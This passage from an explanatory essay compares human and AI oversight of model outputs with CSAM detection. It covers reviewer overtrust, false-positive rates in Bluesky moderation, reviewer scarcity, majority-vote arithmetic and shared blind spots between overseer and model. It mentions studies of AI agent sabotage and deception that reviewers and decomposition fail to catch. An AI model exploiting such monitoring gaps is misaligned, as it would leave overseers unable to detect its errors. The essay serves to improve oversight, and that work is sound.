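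Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one experiment, 192 people discussed hard questions with GPT-4, and some first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, although it helped when GPT-4 was wrong. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Letting reviewers look things up is therefore not enough if they start out expecting the model to be right.

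These participants were mostly ordinary people working online, so trained specialists might do better. But specialists use shortcuts too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced programmers assumed an AI agent's code was correct because it passed its tests.

### What carries over from image detection

In text, as in images, a larger share of flags are wrong when harmful content is rare. In a random sample of Bluesky posts, 2.7% were harmful and 55% of the best model's flags were right. Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84% were harmful and 88% of the flags were right.

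The false-positive rate changed even more. The precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report imply that the model wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless random posts, but about two thirds of the harmless posts that Bluesky had labelled. Those posts presumably looked harmful enough that Bluesky's system mislabelled them too. Like family photographs in CSAM detection, they are a small group with a far higher error rate than average.

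Reviewers are just as scarce. The DeepMind system sent about 15% of sentences to people, who judged around 25 an hour. If a chatbot produced a million such sentences a day, checking 15% of them once would take about 6,000 hours of work a day. A real company would have to send a far smaller share to reviewers, and the number of reviewers would again determine the threshold for review.

Data and the people judging it also change over time. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably helped partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, so a developer can't test a review process once and assume it will work equally well with the next model.

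The need to sample unflagged output also applies here. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky hadn't flagged but that closely resembled posts it had. They judged 34.6% to be harmful, about 13 times the share in the random sample. Searching near known failures is therefore an efficient way to find more of them. It won't find new kinds of failure that don't resemble known ones, so a developer still needs some random samples.

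### Where the analogy breaks

Experts disagree about some CSAM, but they can usually recognise it by looking. A false medical claim or a subtle flaw in a long program may look perfectly good to everyone who reads it. More reviewers won't necessarily help either. If three people each judge a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

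3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each individual is right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If each is right only 44% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time, so voting makes the result slightly worse. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on 64 questions about sabotage by AI agents, where individuals were right 43.8% of the time and majorities 42.2%, though the difference means little with so few questions.

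Splitting a hard question into easier ones, a standard proposal in scalable oversight, can also fail. The researchers had GPT-5-mini do this, and it helped on some tasks, such as questions about long texts, but not on the deception tasks. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

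CSAM detection also starts from millions of images that people have examined and confirmed. For many failures of AI systems, nobody has such a collection. Anthropic's synthetic examples get their labels from the categories used to generate them, so they can be used to test whether a classifier has learned those categories, but not whether the categories cover everything dangerous. For deception by a model more capable than its evaluators, a developer may not have even a few confirmed natural cases.

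The third difference is that an AI overseer may have the same blind spots as the model it checks. Image classifiers can share mistakes too, but a company that uses one language model to check another often trains both on similar data. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, are Claude models. This is a bigger problem for factual errors than for weapons information, because a checker that learned the same falsehood will approve it, while weapons information is there in the text whichever model wrote it.

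Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and an overseer with independent errors catches 90% of them, so 10 get through. If 30 of the 100 instead come from a falsehood that both models learned, and the overseer catches none of those but still catches 90% of the rest, 37 get through.

*READY or Not* (2026) proposes measuring how often human review succeeds instead of assuming that it does, and warns that compulsory review can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. Where experts can't recognise a failure on sight, a developer can measure the success rate by planting errors, because it then knows which answers are wrong. It takes answers it has good reason to believe are correct, changes a number or a step in each, and counts how many of the changes its overseers and reviewers catch. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though. If a model related to the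 one being tested writes them, they may also leave out mistakes that both models share, so people or another company's model should write some of them.
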